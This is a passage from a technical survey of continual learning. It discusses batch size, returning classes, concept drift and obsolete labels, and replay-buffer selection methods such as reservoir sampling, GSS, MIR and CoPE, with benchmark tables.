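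Half of each batch is new, so going through CIFAR-10's 50,000 images takes 5,000 updates with batches of 20 but only about 195 with batches of 512. Bhatnagar and colleagues also suggest that large batches overfit the stored pictures by reusing them more often. With a one-to-one ratio, however, the total number of replayed pictures stays the same, so the lack of updates seems the likelier cause. (They also enlarged the memory for batches of 512.)

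*Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* held the number of updates fixed while reducing the replay batch from 256 samples to 4. The full method's accuracy fell only slightly, from 91.6% to 91.1%, with 8 samples, and to 89.7% with 4. Simpler versions got worse with small batches, so matching the number of updates doesn't always remove the effect of batch size.

Without such controls, studies can find opposite effects of batch size. In Sun and colleagues' graph experiments, larger batches also increased the overlap between tasks, and every method improved by 1.2 to 6.7 points. *Theoretical Foundations of Continual Learning via Drift-Plus-Penalty* (2026) reports that larger batches lowered average accuracy on Split CIFAR-10 and Split TinyImageNet in offline training.

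Even with a fixed batch size, forgetting depends on the length of each one-sided run. *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) trained a small network in a single pass with batches of 128 and varied only the amount of data per task. Forgetting rose sharply with more data and then levelled off. Part of the rise may be because a network that has learned a task better has more to forget.

The replay ratio has had a modest effect in language models. *SuRe* (2025) fixed the memory at 300 samples and averaged over three task orders. Reducing replay from one stored sample for every 2 new ones to one for every 16 lowered accuracy with random selection from 70.96% to 66.25%. The ratio may matter less if all the old data remain available. *Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025) found no benefit from putting equal numbers of old and new samples in each batch instead of mixing them in proportion to dataset size.

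*I2CANSAY* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence on the number of classes. It took pretrained vision transformers and trained them in a single pass on the same CIFAR-100 images under three class schedules. The table shows final accuracy in per cent. L2P, DualPrompt and CODA are prompt methods, and each could store 3,000 samples in these experiments.

| Method | Five classes at a time | One class at a time | Gaussian mixing |
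|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 27.3 | 8.4 | 47.8 |
| DualPrompt | 30.5 | 10.2 | 49.1 |
| CODA | 33.3 | 14.3 | 56.7 |
| I2CANSAY | 77.2 | 76.6 | 77.3 |

The three prompt methods lose about 20 points when classes arrive one at a time rather than five at a time. Batch normalisation is unlikely to be the reason, since the model is a vision transformer. The comparison changes the number of switches as well as the number of classes per session, because 100 one-class sessions have 99 switches and 20 five-class sessions have 19. The methods do best with Gaussian mixing, although it has no marked boundaries.

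The schedule barely affects Dong and colleagues' own method. The method keeps the feature layers frozen and records the mean and spread of each class's features. For every new picture, it generates an artificial feature vector for a randomly chosen old class, so the classifier trains on other classes even when the incoming batch contains only one.

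## New classes, returning classes and changed meanings

In many of the streams described so far, each class appears only once and labels never change meaning. Outside these benchmarks, a robot may see the same mug again next week, and a shopper may stop liking things they used to buy. A learner should respond differently to each kind of change.

| Change | Example | What the learner should do |
|---|---|---|
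| A new class appears | A biologist discovers a species of frog | Add the class and keep the old ones |
| An old class returns | A robot goes back to a room it visited last month | Recover what it knew and refine it |
| A label changes its meaning | Doctors split one disease into two | Replace the old answer and keep whatever is still true |

### Virtual and real drift

Concept drift is a change in the data distribution over time. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (Lesort, Caccia and Rish, 2021) describes it using p(x), which is how often each input occurs, and p(y|x), which is how likely each label is for a given input.

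Virtual drift changes the input distribution p(x) but not p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input. For example, a model that learned to detect bicycles in summer street images may later have to detect them in snow. The images change, but what counts as a bicycle doesn't. Real drift changes p(y|x). If doctors decide that one disease is really two, the same symptoms now call for a different diagnosis.

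New and returning classes usually count as virtual drift, but a new class can make old labels wrong. If biologists had previously classified the new frog as a known species, some of the classifier's training labels are now wrong. Lesort and colleagues mention a similar case in image segmentation, where annotators first mark an object as background and later give it its own class. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls a drift virtual only if every input seen so far keeps its label.

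They also distinguish two forms of virtual drift. Expansionary drift brings inputs from a region that was absent from the earlier training data. Zoom-in drift concentrates inputs in a region that was rare before. The learner has only a rough approximation of the class boundary there, so it needs further training even though nothing it learned was false.

Real drift often affects only some inputs. Splitting one disease changes nothing about the others, so a learner has to discard the labels that are now false without losing knowledge that is still valid. It can also be unclear which kind of drift has occurred. Lesort and colleagues treat weather forecasting in a warming climate as an unchanged problem with new inputs, but if the same observations now lead to different weather, p(y|x) has changed as well.

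### Generating streams with returning classes

*Class-Incremental Learning with Repetition* provides two generators for streams in which new classes appear and old ones can return. The slot-based generator divides a dataset into N chunks with K slots each and fills each slot with samples of one class. Every sample appears exactly once. With MNIST and N = 5, setting K to 2 gives Split MNIST, and setting it to 10 puts every digit in every chunk. If K is 4, each digit appears in two chunks, with half of its images in each.

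The sampling-based generator has four settings:

- the number of chunks
- the number of samples per chunk
- a probability distribution for when each class first appears
- a repetition probability for each class, which is its chance of appearing in any later chunk

With a repetition probability of 0.2, a class appears in one chunk in five on average, but it has an 11% chance of being absent from the next ten. This generator samples from the dataset again for each chunk, so individual images can also return and the stream can be any length.

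The learner can shuffle each chunk and knows where it ends, so these streams still have boundaries. However, a chunk's classes can return in later chunks.

### Repetition as free replay

Returning classes provide implicit rehearsal, as blurred boundaries do. When cats reappear, their gradients raise the network's output for cats again, as replayed examples would. Over a long stretch of the stream, each class contributes to the updates in proportion to its frequency, as in a shuffled stream. Individual chunks are still unbalanced, so how much the network forgets a class between appearances depends on how long the class is absent and how far the weights move in the meantime.

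This form of replay uses no memory and can provide new images of a class, whereas a buffer can only repeat old ones. However, the learner cannot control which classes return or when.

*Class-Incremental Learning with Repetition* tested the effect of repeating classes on a CIFAR-100 stream of 500 chunks, with a repetition probability of 0.2. Early in the stream, plain sequential training lost all accuracy on a class as soon as the class was missing from a chunk. Later, the drops became smaller and accuracy on missing classes rose. Replay's accuracy was about 25 points higher than that of plain sequential training after 100 chunks, but only 7 points higher after 500.

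The network also changed less as the stream went on. Its early layers, which tend to detect general visual features, stabilized while the later ones kept adapting. Part of the improvement may come from more training, because the stream repeats pictures as well as classes.

In *Is Class-Incremental Enough for Continual Learning?*, Cossu, Graffieti and colleagues (2021) argue that benchmarks in which old classes never return exaggerate forgetting and make replay look more essential than it is. They also suggest that a learner may not need to remember a pattern that never occurs again. That depends on how much harm a mistake would do, since a rare disease may be worth remembering even if no case has appeared for years.

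### How repetition changes the ranking of methods

With the slot-based generator, replay's lead shrank as repetition increased, though the other methods needed a lot of repetition to catch up. Distillation gained the most from repetition and eventually overtook replay on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs. Elastic weight consolidation worked best with a very weak penalty, so it added little to the benefit of repetition.

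*Continual Learning in the Presence of Repetition* (Hemati, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 competition that used the sampling-based generator. Each CIFAR-100 stream had 50 chunks of 2,000 pictures, and competitors could not store any. The table compares three of the finalists with ordinary methods. It shows final accuracy in per cent, both averaged over three streams with repetition and on one stream without repetition, which had 20 chunks with five new classes each.

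| Method | With repetition | Without repetition |
|---|---|---|
| HAT-CIR (winner) | 62.75 | 24.30 |
| Horde | 41.11 | 3.39 |
| DWGRNet | 40.91 | 7.59 |
| Replay, 2,000 stored pictures | 21.91 | 25.35 |
| Plain sequential | 7.83 | 1.67 |
| Joint training | 65.12 | 65.12 |

All three finalists combine several networks trained on different chunks. HAT-CIR trains two new networks on each chunk and scores each class with the networks from the last three chunks that contained it, weighted 1, 2 and 3 from oldest to newest. If cats appeared in chunks 4, 20, 31 and 45, the score for "cat" would come from the networks trained on chunks 20, 31 and 45, and those from chunk 45 would count for half of it.

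If classes never repeat, only one pair of networks is trained on cats, and it learns to distinguish them from just four other classes. When cats return alongside different classes, later networks learn to distinguish them from those classes. Hemati and colleagues suggest that this variety is one reason combined networks do so well.

The results do not show that repetition alone makes HAT-CIR better than replay, because HAT-CIR, the winning entry, used 100 networks and the replay baseline used one. Plain training also did poorly despite the repetition, perhaps because it had much less time to accumulate knowledge over 50 chunks than over 500.

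### Repetition without stored samples

*Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection* (Tscheschner, Veas and Masana, 2025) compares methods that store no past pictures. Both of its main CIFAR-100 streams begin with 50 classes. One then adds five new classes in each of ten chunks and never repeats earlier classes. The other continues with 99 chunks of 2,000 pictures, and each of the 100 classes has a 15% chance of appearing in each chunk. The table gives accuracy on the classes seen so far, averaged over the stream and five runs.

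| Method | Without repetition | With repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential | 14.2 | 36.2 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 45.9 | 47.7 |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 45.9 | 49.3 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| PASS | 62.1 | 30.2 |
| FeTrIL | 61.4 | 46.5 |
| Horde | 62.9 | 54.4 |

PASS goes from one of the best methods to the worst in the table. It summarises the features of each old class, generates artificial features from these summaries, and uses distillation to keep the network's features stable. Tscheschner and colleagues suspect that small chunks give PASS a poor estimate of each class (a chunk with 15 classes has only about 133 pictures of each), and that distillation then carries the error forward.

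FeTrIL avoids this problem by freezing its features after the first chunk, and Horde avoids it by combining several frozen networks. FeTrIL still lost 15 points. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repetition, because the stream with repetition also provides only half of the usual training data for the first 50 classes. This probably hurts any method that depends on good features from the start.

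Elastic weight consolidation gained 1.8 points and Memory Aware Synapses 3.4, with standard deviations of about 3, although Tscheschner and colleagues describe the weight-penalty methods as greatly improved. These methods rose in the ranking mainly because others fell. Only plain training clearly gained from the change of stream.

Even these results required the researchers to compute the loss only over the classes in the current chunk and freeze the output weights of the other classes. Without this restriction, plain training and both weight-penalty methods collapsed, and accuracy on a class depended on how recently it had appeared. Weight penalties can therefore benefit from repetition, but they need separate protection against the softmax bias towards recent classes.

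Giving some classes a higher chance of returning than others made little difference, usually about two points or less. However, each chunk still had the same number of pictures for every class in it. A stream where common classes also make up most of each chunk could be harder.

### Rare classes

If common classes return often, a replay buffer can use its space for rare ones. *Class-Incremental Learning with Repetition* proposes frequency-aware replay, which counts how many chunks have contained each class and gives less frequent classes more slots in the buffer. If a rare class has too few samples to fill its slots, common classes get the unused ones.

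One experiment used a CIFAR-100 stream in which 90% of the classes appeared in every chunk after their first appearance, and the other 10% each had a 0.1 probability of reappearing in each later chunk. The table gives final accuracy in per cent.

| Method | All classes | Classes missing from the last chunk |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential | 58.0 | 5.0 |
| Replay, random sample of the stream | 57.7 | 11.4 |
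| Replay, equal space per class | 59.5 | 30.9 |
| Frequency-aware replay | 60.8 | 52.2 |

Overall accuracy barely distinguishes the methods because the common classes dominate it. On missing classes, frequency-aware replay leads plain training by 47 points.

### Losing a class when it returns

Some methods work only if no class returns. CWR+, the predecessor of CWR*, sets its working output weights to zero before each chunk of data. After training, it overwrites the stored weights of the classes in that chunk. When a class returns, this erases the weights learned from its earlier examples.

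In NICv2-391, a mug appears in eight training videos of similar length. After the last one, CWR+ would recognise the mug using only the output weights learned from that video, with its particular lighting and background. Lomonaco and colleagues designed CWR* to fix this by averaging the old and new weights. Under its square-root rule, the weights from the last round of training make up 1/(√7 + 1), or about 27%, of the average.

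### When stored labels become false

Replay assumes that old labels are still correct. Suppose that the correct label for an input has changed from 1 to 0, and that each update mixes equal numbers of new samples labelled 0 and stored ones labelled 1. If the network gives label 1 a probability of p, the average loss is

L(p) = −½ log(1 − p) − ½ log p

The derivative is ½/(1 − p) − ½/p, which is zero at p = 0.5. The loss is therefore lowest when the network gives both labels equal probability. Further training or a larger network would not help, because a network can give only one output for the same input.

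More generally, the loss is lowest when p equals the share of obsolete labels among the samples of that input. If the share is 20%, the network still predicts the right label, but with less confidence. The problem can get worse once new samples stop arriving. If the buffer holds 80 samples of the input with the obsolete label and 20 with the current one, replay alone pulls p towards 0.8, and the network goes back to predicting the obsolete label.

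Cossu and colleagues, in their 2026 guide, compared virtual and real drift on MNIST. For virtual drift, the learner always had to decide whether a digit was odd or even, but each task brought a new pair of digits. For real drift, all ten digits were present throughout, but the question changed: whether a digit was even, greater than 4, a multiple of three, prime (counting 1), or between 2 and 5.

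They measured performance with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for chance-level performance. The table gives the average kappa over the current and all earlier tasks, measured after each task.

| Method | Virtual drift | Real drift |
|---|---|---|
| Replay, 500 stored pictures | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| A-GEM | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| Plain sequential | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Adaptive random forest | 0.40 | 0.24 |

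(A-GEM uses stored samples to block updates that would raise the loss on them. An adaptive random forest is a group of decision trees with built-in drift detectors.)

No method could have scored well on this measure under real drift, because it includes the old questions and the learner doesn't know which question a test picture belongs to. The low scores therefore don't show that the four methods failed. If all digits are equally common and "yes" always has the same output, a learner that answered every current question perfectly would average only about 0.22. Replay's slightly higher score may come from keeping obsolete answers.

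Performance on incoming samples is better evidence. On this measure, replay had much more difficulty learning each new question than plain training did, and the decision trees did best.

Withholding the task identifier also necessarily makes the problem harder in this experiment. Unlike on Split MNIST, the correct answer here depends on the task, so a learner could answer all five questions only if it had the identifier.

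Lesort and colleagues point out that old labels may still be useful after a real drift. A hospital might want the current name of a disease for new patients and the old name for searching its archives. A network could learn both names if its input included the date of the record, but without the date or a similar clue it can learn only one.

### The reactive subspace buffer

*Class-Incremental Experience Replay for Continual Learning under Concept Drift* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2021) describes a replay buffer that can correct obsolete labels. Its example is a system that learns which pictures a user likes. The buffer groups similar samples into clusters. Each cluster has a label, a store of up to 100 samples and a window of the latest 100 labelled samples.

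Suppose the user used to like pictures of cats and now dislikes them. An ordinary clustered buffer would put the new cats in a "dislike" cluster but continue to replay old cats from the "like" cluster. The reactive subspace buffer handles each new sample as follows:

1. It finds the nearest cluster. If the cluster has the same label as the sample, the buffer adds the sample to the cluster's store and window.
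2. If the labels differ but the sample lies within the cluster, the buffer adds it only to the window. Once the window contains enough samples with a different label, the buffer switches the cluster to the new majority label and updates it from the window.
3. If the cluster does not switch, the buffer adds the sample to the nearest cluster with the right label, or starts a new one.

The buffer also regularly splits clusters with mixed labels and removes very small ones. It replays uncertain clusters less often. If c₁ and c₂ are the counts of the two most common labels in a cluster's window, the chance of replaying a sample from it is tanh[4(c₁ − c₂)/(c₁ + c₂)]. This is nearly 100% for a 90–10 split, 66% for 60–40 and zero for 50–50. The learner needs no signal that a drift has occurred.

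Korycki and Krawczyk tested the method on five image datasets. They gave each class a "like" or "dislike" label and presented one class at a time. The learner saw only these labels. In the drifting streams, two classes switched labels after every three or four unchanged chunks. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results as a percentage of the accuracy of a network retrained offline after each chunk.

| Method | No drift | Label changes |
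|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential | 55.96 | 58.84 |
| Replay, oldest samples | 91.06 | 56.35 |
| Replay, newest samples | 92.98 | 79.18 |
| Ordinary clustered buffer | 96.75 | 70.04 |
| Reactive subspace buffer | 97.40 | 95.45 |

When labels changed, replaying the oldest samples was slightly worse than no replay. Keeping only the newest samples helped the network adapt but made it forget older classes. Across all five datasets, the reactive buffer scored 92–99% with label changes, compared with 67–73% for the ordinary clustered buffer.

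However, the test suits the method well. The network used pretrained features, and the offline baseline reached 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the classes were easy to separate. Each change also reversed the label of an entire class. Gradual changes, or changes that affect only part of a cluster, would be harder to track.

*Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment* (2025) argues that relabelling old samples may not improve accuracy and can waste space in the buffer. It instead combines a drift detector with a method for updating the buffer. Relabelling makes most sense when only the label has changed. If the appearance of a class has changed too, its old pictures may no longer be useful under any label.

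### Why two research traditions want different things

Cossu and colleagues' guide contrasts continual learning with streaming machine learning, which mainly deals with data that arrive in real time, such as sensor readings. A streaming model typically processes each sample once, uses little memory, and must be able to predict at any time. Researchers test the model on each new sample before training it on that sample. Old knowledge matters only if it helps with current data, so the model can discard the rest and relearn it if an old pattern returns.

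Continual learning research usually presents a fixed dataset in parts. The old labels remain true and the final test covers everything seen so far, so forgetting is always a mistake. Continual learning researchers have mostly assumed that drift is virtual, while streaming researchers have often seen little reason to distinguish virtual from real drift, since both require an update. Each tradition's priorities make sense for its usual data, but neither suits a stream that contains both kinds of drift.

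The guide proposes combining both goals in what it calls streaming continual learning. Researchers would measure accuracy on incoming samples as well as retention of earlier material. The guide suggests one design with a fast learner that adapts to current data and a slow learner that builds lasting knowledge. The fast learner would signal which old patterns are relevant again, and the slow learner would supply features that make new patterns easier to learn. This design comes from a theory that the brain has separate systems for fast and slow learning.

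The MNIST experiment did not test this proposal. Cossu and colleagues expect methods with separate modules for different concepts to handle real drift better than replay, because contradictory labels would no longer affect the same weights. They did not test these methods either. A data-incremental learner would have to infer from the stream when to add a module and which one to use.

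## Choosing what to store and replay without task labels

When task boundaries are given, a replay method can divide its buffer in advance. GEM, for example, gives each of T tasks an equal share of the buffer's M slots and fills that share with the task's last samples. In data-incremental learning, T and the task boundaries are unknown, so the method needs a storage rule that it can apply to each sample on arrival. It also has to choose which stored samples to replay, because replaying the whole buffer for every incoming batch would take too long.

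### Reservoir sampling

Reservoir sampling is the usual rule for filling the buffer. It keeps a random sample of everything seen so far, and the learner only has to count the samples:

1. Store the first M samples.
2. When sample number n arrives, draw a random whole number i from 1 to n.
3. If i is at most M, put the new sample in slot i and discard the one that was there. Otherwise, discard the new sample.

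The new sample enters the buffer with probability M/n. Older samples have the same probability of being there. Suppose that each of the first n − 1 samples is in the buffer with probability M/(n − 1). The new sample replaces a particular stored one only if i is the number of its slot, which has probability 1/n. The older sample is therefore still there with probability

M/(n − 1) × (1 − 1/n) = M/n

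When n = M, every sample is in the buffer with probability 1, so the rule holds at the start and at every later step. With a 300-slot buffer, the 301st sample almost always enters, and the 3,000th has a 10% chance of entering.

Other random rules can work much worse than reservoir sampling. *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning* used a baseline that adds every new batch to the buffer and then discards samples at random until M are left. With 1,000 slots and batches of ten, a stored sample has a 1,000/1,010 chance of staying in the buffer after each batch. A task of 2,000 samples has 200 batches, so about 14% of the samples stored before the task remain at its end. After five equal CIFAR-10 tasks, the buffer held 849 samples from the last task, 127 from the fourth and 24 from the first three combined. Reservoir sampling would have kept about 200 from each. The learner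 described earlier that finished with 0% accuracy on its first blurred CIFAR-10 task used this baseline's rule.

### Unequal tasks and class-balanced buffers

Reservoir sampling reproduces the proportions of the stream, including any imbalance. *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning* tested this on Split MNIST with 2,000 samples of one task, 200 of each of the other four, and a buffer that holds 300 samples. Under reservoir sampling, each of the 2,800 samples has a 10.7% chance of being in the final buffer. The table compares the expected contents with those of a buffer divided equally among the ten digits.

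| | Reservoir | Balanced by class |
|---|---|---|
| Large task | 214 | 60 |
| Each small task | 21 | 60 |
| Each digit in the large task | 107 | 30 |
| Each digit in a small task | 11 | 30 |

Ten random samples from the reservoir would include about seven from the large task and fewer than one from each small task. *Imbalanced Continual Learning with Partitioning Reservoir Sampling* (2020) points out that the buffer has the same problem with long-tailed streams, in which a few classes are common and many are rare. If a digit had only ten samples in the stream above, the final buffer would have a 32% chance of containing none of them.

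A class-balanced buffer needs the label of each sample but no task identifier. The simplest version divides its M slots equally among the K classes seen so far and runs a separate reservoir for each class. When a new class appears, the share of each existing class shrinks to make room. Some slots stay empty if a rare class has too few samples to fill its share.

Class-balanced reservoir sampling, which Chrysakis and Moens proposed in 2020, avoids the waste by filling every slot first. After that, a new sample from a smaller class replaces a random one from the largest class, while a new sample from the largest class can only replace one from its own class. With a single class, the method is the same as ordinary reservoir sampling, as *Information-theoretic Online Memory Selection for Continual Learning* (2022) notes. Both versions add almost no overhead beyond a count for each class.

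Balancing by class helps only if the imbalance shows up in the labels. Suppose the learner in the example above must classify digits as odd or even. A balanced buffer would hold 150 samples of each label, but about 107 of each 150 would still come from the large task. Balancing also does nothing about stored labels that have become false.

### Selecting for diversity with GSS

Gradient-based sample selection, or GSS, tries to keep samples that affect the network in different ways. Let g be the gradient of the loss on a new sample and gᵢ the gradient on an old one. If g · gᵢ is negative, a small step that lowers the loss on the new sample raises it on the old one. Each old sample therefore sets a constraint on the update, g · gᵢ ≥ 0, and the buffer should hold the samples whose constraints best represent the full set. GSS approximates this by choosing M samples with the smallest total cosine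 similarity between their gradients:

minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ (gᵢ · gⱼ) / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖gⱼ‖)

Two nearly identical pictures of a 1 have nearly identical gradients, so storing both adds little.

Solving this exactly is an integer quadratic programming problem. It requires a gradient for every stored sample, and the computation grows polynomially with the size of the buffer, which made it too slow for the paper's main CIFAR-10 experiment. A faster "greedy" version compares each new sample's gradient with those of ten random stored samples and gives the new sample a score c, equal to the highest cosine similarity plus 1. Once the buffer is full, a new sample can enter only if c is below 1, meaning that its gradient points away from all ten. The method then picks a stored sample i, favouring those with high scores Cᵢ, and replaces it with probability Cᵢ/(Cᵢ + c). If the stored sample scores 1.6 and the new one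 0.8, that probability is two thirds.

On the unequal MNIST streams, greedy GSS averaged 78.0% accuracy, the exact version 76.5% and reservoir sampling 69.1%. GSS does not count labels, so it could also help with imbalances that labels do not reveal.

The evidence is much weaker for streams with tasks of equal size. With 300 slots on Split MNIST, greedy GSS scored 82.6% and the random baseline 37.5%, but the baseline used the faulty rule described above. In a similar experiment, De Lange and Tuytelaars got 82.7% with reservoir sampling. On a short CIFAR-10 stream with 1,000 slots, reservoir sampling scored 38.2%, compared with the 33.6% originally reported for GSS.

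GSS also needs a lot of working memory, because a gradient has one number for each weight in the network. A standard ResNet-18 has 11.7 million weights, so at four bytes per number, the eleven gradients in one greedy comparison take up about 515 megabytes. A thousand CIFAR images take up about 3 megabytes. The extra memory might be better used to store more samples. In a small MNIST test with 100 stored samples, enforcing the constraints directly gave 76.3% accuracy, and replaying the selected samples gave 71.3%. Replay with 200 samples reached 78.9% and was much faster than enforcing the constraints.

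### Replaying the samples that the next update would harm

Aljundi, Caccia and colleagues (2019), in *Online Continual Learning with Maximally Interfered Retrieval*, fill the buffer by reservoir sampling but choose carefully what to replay. When a batch of 9s arrives, learning it may make the network worse at recognising 4s and 7s, which can look similar, and have little effect on 0s. Their method, MIR, finds the affected samples by trying out the update first:

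1. Make a temporary copy of the network and train it for one step on the incoming batch alone.
2. Draw 50 random samples from the buffer and compute the loss on each with the original weights θ and the temporary weights θ′.
3. Select the ten samples with the largest increase, ℓ(θ′) − ℓ(θ).
4. Return to the original weights and train on the incoming batch together with those ten samples.

The table gives final accuracy (%) on Split CIFAR-10, with ten new and ten replayed samples per update. A single shuffled pass scored 60.8%.

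| Stored samples | Random replay | MIR |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 27.5 | 29.8 |
| 500 | 33.1 | 40.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.3 | 47.6 |

MIR roughly triples the amount of computation. If a forward pass on one sample takes one unit of computation and a backward pass takes about two, an ordinary update on 20 samples takes 60 units. MIR's trial update on ten samples adds 30, and computing the loss twice on 50 candidates adds 100, for a total of 190. Random replay with five updates per batch uses about 300 units but reached only 42.4% with 1,000 stored samples, so the extra computation alone does not explain MIR's lead in this experiment.

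MIR's lead over random replay was much smaller on other benchmarks. On a stream of 20 Mini-ImageNet tasks, with three updates per batch, Aljundi and colleagues got 25.2% accuracy with MIR and 24.7% with random replay, although MIR led to less forgetting. On Split CIFAR-10, De Lange and Tuytelaars got 42.80% with MIR and 42.48% with random replay.

Aljundi and colleagues also tried to fit more samples into the buffer by compressing each picture from 3,072 numbers to 320. At first this hurt accuracy, because the new pictures were sharper than the reconstructed old ones. The classifier could use sharpness to tell them apart, and it tended to assign every sharp test picture to a recent class. Compressing and reconstructing the new pictures as well removed this difference and greatly improved accuracy. MIR then reduced forgetting on the compressed samples but left average accuracy almost unchanged.

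### CoPE's moving prototypes

De Lange and Tuytelaars proposed Continual Prototype Evolution (CoPE) along with the data-incremental setting. CoPE combines a class-balanced buffer with a classifier similar to the nearest-mean classifier. For each class, it keeps a prototype, a list of numbers representing the typical features of that class, and it assigns a picture to the class with the most similar prototype.

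A prototype that never changed would soon be out of date, because the features change as the network trains. Recomputing it from the whole buffer after every update would be expensive. CoPE instead moves the prototype p of each class in the batch a little towards p̄, the average features of that class's new and replayed samples:

p ← αp + (1 − α)p̄

It then rescales p to length one. With α at 0.99, an old prototype keeps about 37% of its weight after 100 updates. Changing prototypes this slowly helps when the batches are small and noisy. De Lange and Tuytelaars found that lowering α from 0.99 to 0.1 reduced accuracy on Split CIFAR-10 from 48.9% to 44.5%, but changed it by less than half a percentage point on Split MNIST.

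Each update uses ten new samples and ten random ones from the buffer. In outline, the loss for a batch of |B| samples is

L = −(1/|B|) Σᵢ [log P(cᵢ | xᵢ) + Σⱼ log(1 − P(cᵢ | xⱼ))]

Here cᵢ is the class of sample i, and j runs over the samples in the batch that belong to other classes. The first term pulls samples of the same class together, and the second pushes different classes apart. P is a softmax over the similarities between a sample and the prototypes, each divided by a temperature τ. If a picture has a similarity of 0.9 to the cat prototype and 0.7 to the dog prototype, τ = 1 gives "cat" a probability of 55%. CoPE usually sets τ to 0.1, which raises this to 88%.

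CoPE's loss also uses the other samples in the batch as temporary stand-ins for their class prototypes. In one run on Split MNIST, removing these stand-ins lowered accuracy from 94.5% to 90.9%. Like the nearest-mean classifier, CoPE avoids bias in the output layer, but imbalanced batches can still distort its features.

Small batches limit what the loss can compare. When all 100 classes of Split CIFAR-100 are in the buffer, ten replayed samples cover at most ten of them, usually with one sample each. Training with only the term that pushes classes apart reached 49.3% on Split CIFAR-10, about the same as the full loss, but only 9.4% on Split CIFAR-100, where the full loss reached 21.6%. De Lange and Tuytelaars attribute the low Split CIFAR-100 result to the large number of classes and the batch size of only ten.

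### CoPE on balanced and imbalanced streams

The next table gives final accuracy (%) on the standard Split CIFAR-10 stream, where all classes are equally common.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Several shuffled passes | 83.02 |
| One shuffled pass | 62.31 |
| CoPE | 48.92 |
| CN-DPM | 45.21 |
| MIR | 42.80 |
| Reservoir replay | 42.48 |
| CoPE's buffer with the ordinary loss | 39.73 |
| GSS | 38.45 |
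| iCaRL | 37.32 |
| GEM | 24.13 |
| Plain sequential | 18.55 |

(CN-DPM adds new networks as the data change. iCaRL stores samples of each class and classifies pictures by the nearest class average.)

Reservoir replay recovers more than half of the 44-point gap between plain sequential training and one shuffled pass, and CoPE recovers about 70%. Both also train on replayed samples, unlike the shuffled pass. With the ordinary loss, CoPE's balanced buffer did slightly worse than a reservoir, so the buffer does not explain CoPE's lead here. This is unsurprising, because a reservoir filled from a balanced stream is already close to balanced.

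Differences in computation also make it harder to interpret the earlier finding that CoPE slightly beat a single shuffled pass on Split CIFAR-100. De Lange and Tuytelaars allowed several updates per batch on this stream and reported the best setting for each method, which was five updates for CoPE and one for both the shuffled baseline and reservoir replay.

They also tested streams in which one task was much larger than the others. The table gives the average accuracy over five such streams for each dataset, with 300 stored samples for MNIST, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 5,000 for CIFAR-100.

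| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir replay | 69.7 | 31.4 | 11.8 |
| MIR | 70.9 | 29.6 | 17.8 |
| GSS | 78.9 | 30.6 | 10.8 |
| CoPE's buffer with the ordinary loss | 80.4 | 34.5 | 11.9 |
| CoPE | 84.4 | 37.4 | 18.6 |

On MNIST, CoPE beats reservoir replay by 15 points, and its balanced buffer accounts for about 11 of them. The buffer alone beats GSS, even though the GSS figure is from the better of its two versions on each stream. The buffer accounts for about half of CoPE's lead on CIFAR-10 and almost none of it on CIFAR-100. MIR nearly matches CoPE there with an ordinary reservoir buffer.

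CoPE also needs much less computation than GSS or MIR, because it requires no trial update and no gradients beyond those used for training. Its prototypes take up little memory. De Lange and Tuytelaars calculate that storing prototypes of 1,024 numbers each for 1,000 classes would take about 9% as much memory as a copy of ResNet-18.

### Expandable memories

Class-balanced buffers need labels, so they cannot organise an unlabelled stream. *Online Task-Free Continual Learning via Dynamic Expansionable Memory Distribution* (Ye and Bors, 2025) groups samples by their features instead. Its memory has a long-term part, which holds groups of similar samples, and a temporary part for samples that don't fit into a full group.

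For each incoming batch, the learner measures the distance from every sample to the average features of every group. If all of these distances exceed a threshold, it starts a new group. Otherwise, each sample joins the nearest group, or goes into the temporary part of the memory if that group is full. When the whole memory is full, the learner discards temporary samples to make room. Once none are left, it finds the two most similar groups and deletes the one that is less distinct from the rest. The number of groups can grow, but the memory never held more than 2,000 samples in the experiments.

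On Split MNIST, the learner started roughly one new group for each new digit, without seeing any labels. This result depended on the threshold, which was set to 0.053. A lower threshold would split single digits into several groups, and a higher one would merge different digits into the same group.

Ye and Bors mainly tested how well a model could generate pictures like those in the stream. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features of generated and real pictures and is lower when they are more alike. Their method scored 73.3 on Split CIFAR-10, compared with 76.6 for the best competitor. It also did better when half the classes had only 200 pictures each, averaging 51.8 against 54.7 over four datasets. But none of the competitors was a plain reservoir with the same picture generator, so the results do not show how much the grouping contributes. They also do not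 show whether the grouping would make a classifier more accurate.

### Elaborate selection at equal computing cost

In the largest test with equal compute, elaborate selection did worse than simple replay. *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) started with a network trained on ImageNet's thousand classes and added another thousand over 20 steps. At each step, simple methods could make 400 updates of 1,500 images each. Methods that chose images by clustering, high loss or uncertainty could make only 200, because choosing used the rest of the compute.

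These compute-heavy methods did significantly worse than drawing images at random. Among the methods that needed little compute, random and class-balanced drawing performed similarly, although balancing raised average accuracy by 2.5 points when the new classes arrived in shuffled order. Training only on the newest data also took little compute, but the network forgot the original classes.

This experiment tests what to replay but not what to store, because every method could keep all past images. Prabhu and colleagues also left out GSS and MIR because they judged that neither could scale to such large datasets. Their result therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from careful selection when the buffer is very small.

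*A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation on Online Continual Learning* (Soutif-Cormerais, Cossu and colleagues, 2023) used small buffers and tuned each method with 200 trials. All methods trained on randomly altered copies of the images and made the same number of updates per batch. The table gives final accuracy in per cent. SCR trains its features by comparing samples, and GDumb trains a new network only on a class-balanced buffer.

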